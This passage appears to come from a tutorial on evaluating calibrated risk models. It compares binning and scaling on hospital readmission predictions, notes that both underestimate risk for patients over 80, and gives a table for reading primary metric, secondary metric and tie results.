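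The results for all 6,000 patients are not good evidence that either method is better calibrated overall. Counting wins would favor binning, which has the better value in five rows out of six, but all five are calibration metrics on which both methods' values are about what chance would produce for a perfectly calibrated model. Binning's ECE also has a lower chance value at each bin count, because its five outputs occupy fewer bins.

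Scaling has the better Brier score because it separates patients whom binning groups together. With a 25% risk threshold for home visits, for example, nurses using scaling would visit the 600 patients in the sixth row, of whom 174 were readmitted. Nurses using binning would visit none of them, because it predicts a 24% risk for each.

Most importantly, the subgroup rows show that both methods underestimate readmissions among patients aged 80 or over. Of these 900 patients, 360 were readmitted, but scaling predicted only 297 and binning 288. Both methods also overestimate the risk for younger patients, which hides the error in the overall figures. The hospital should choose scaling, but it needs to correct the predictions for older patients before relying on them.

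### Reading agreement, disagreement and ties

The conclusion depends first on the paired interval for the primary metric, and then on whether any secondary metric reliably favours the other model. A secondary metric does so reliably if its paired interval excludes zero after correction for the number of metrics tested.

| Primary metric | Secondary metrics | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Interval excludes zero | None reliably favours the other model | The model wins |
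| Interval excludes zero | At least one reliably favours the other model | The model wins on the primary metric only; report the conflict and which users it affects |
| Interval includes zero | Any result | No winner |

The hospital's comparison belongs in the first row. If binning had been reliably better for patients over 80, the comparison would belong in the second row, and a clinic for older people might reasonably have chosen binning.

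The third row applies even if the same model scores better on every secondary metric, since those metrics may share most of their noise. Authors may report this pattern as a reason for a larger study, but they should not make a secondary metric primary after seeing the results.

A tie also does not prove that two models are equally good. With 600 patients instead of 6,000, the same difference in Brier score would have an interval of about −0.002 to 0.004, which is compatible with a slight loss or with a gain three times as large as the one observed. To claim equivalence, an author has to state beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, and the whole interval has to lie within it. Otherwise the sensible choice is the model that is cheaper or simpler to maintain.
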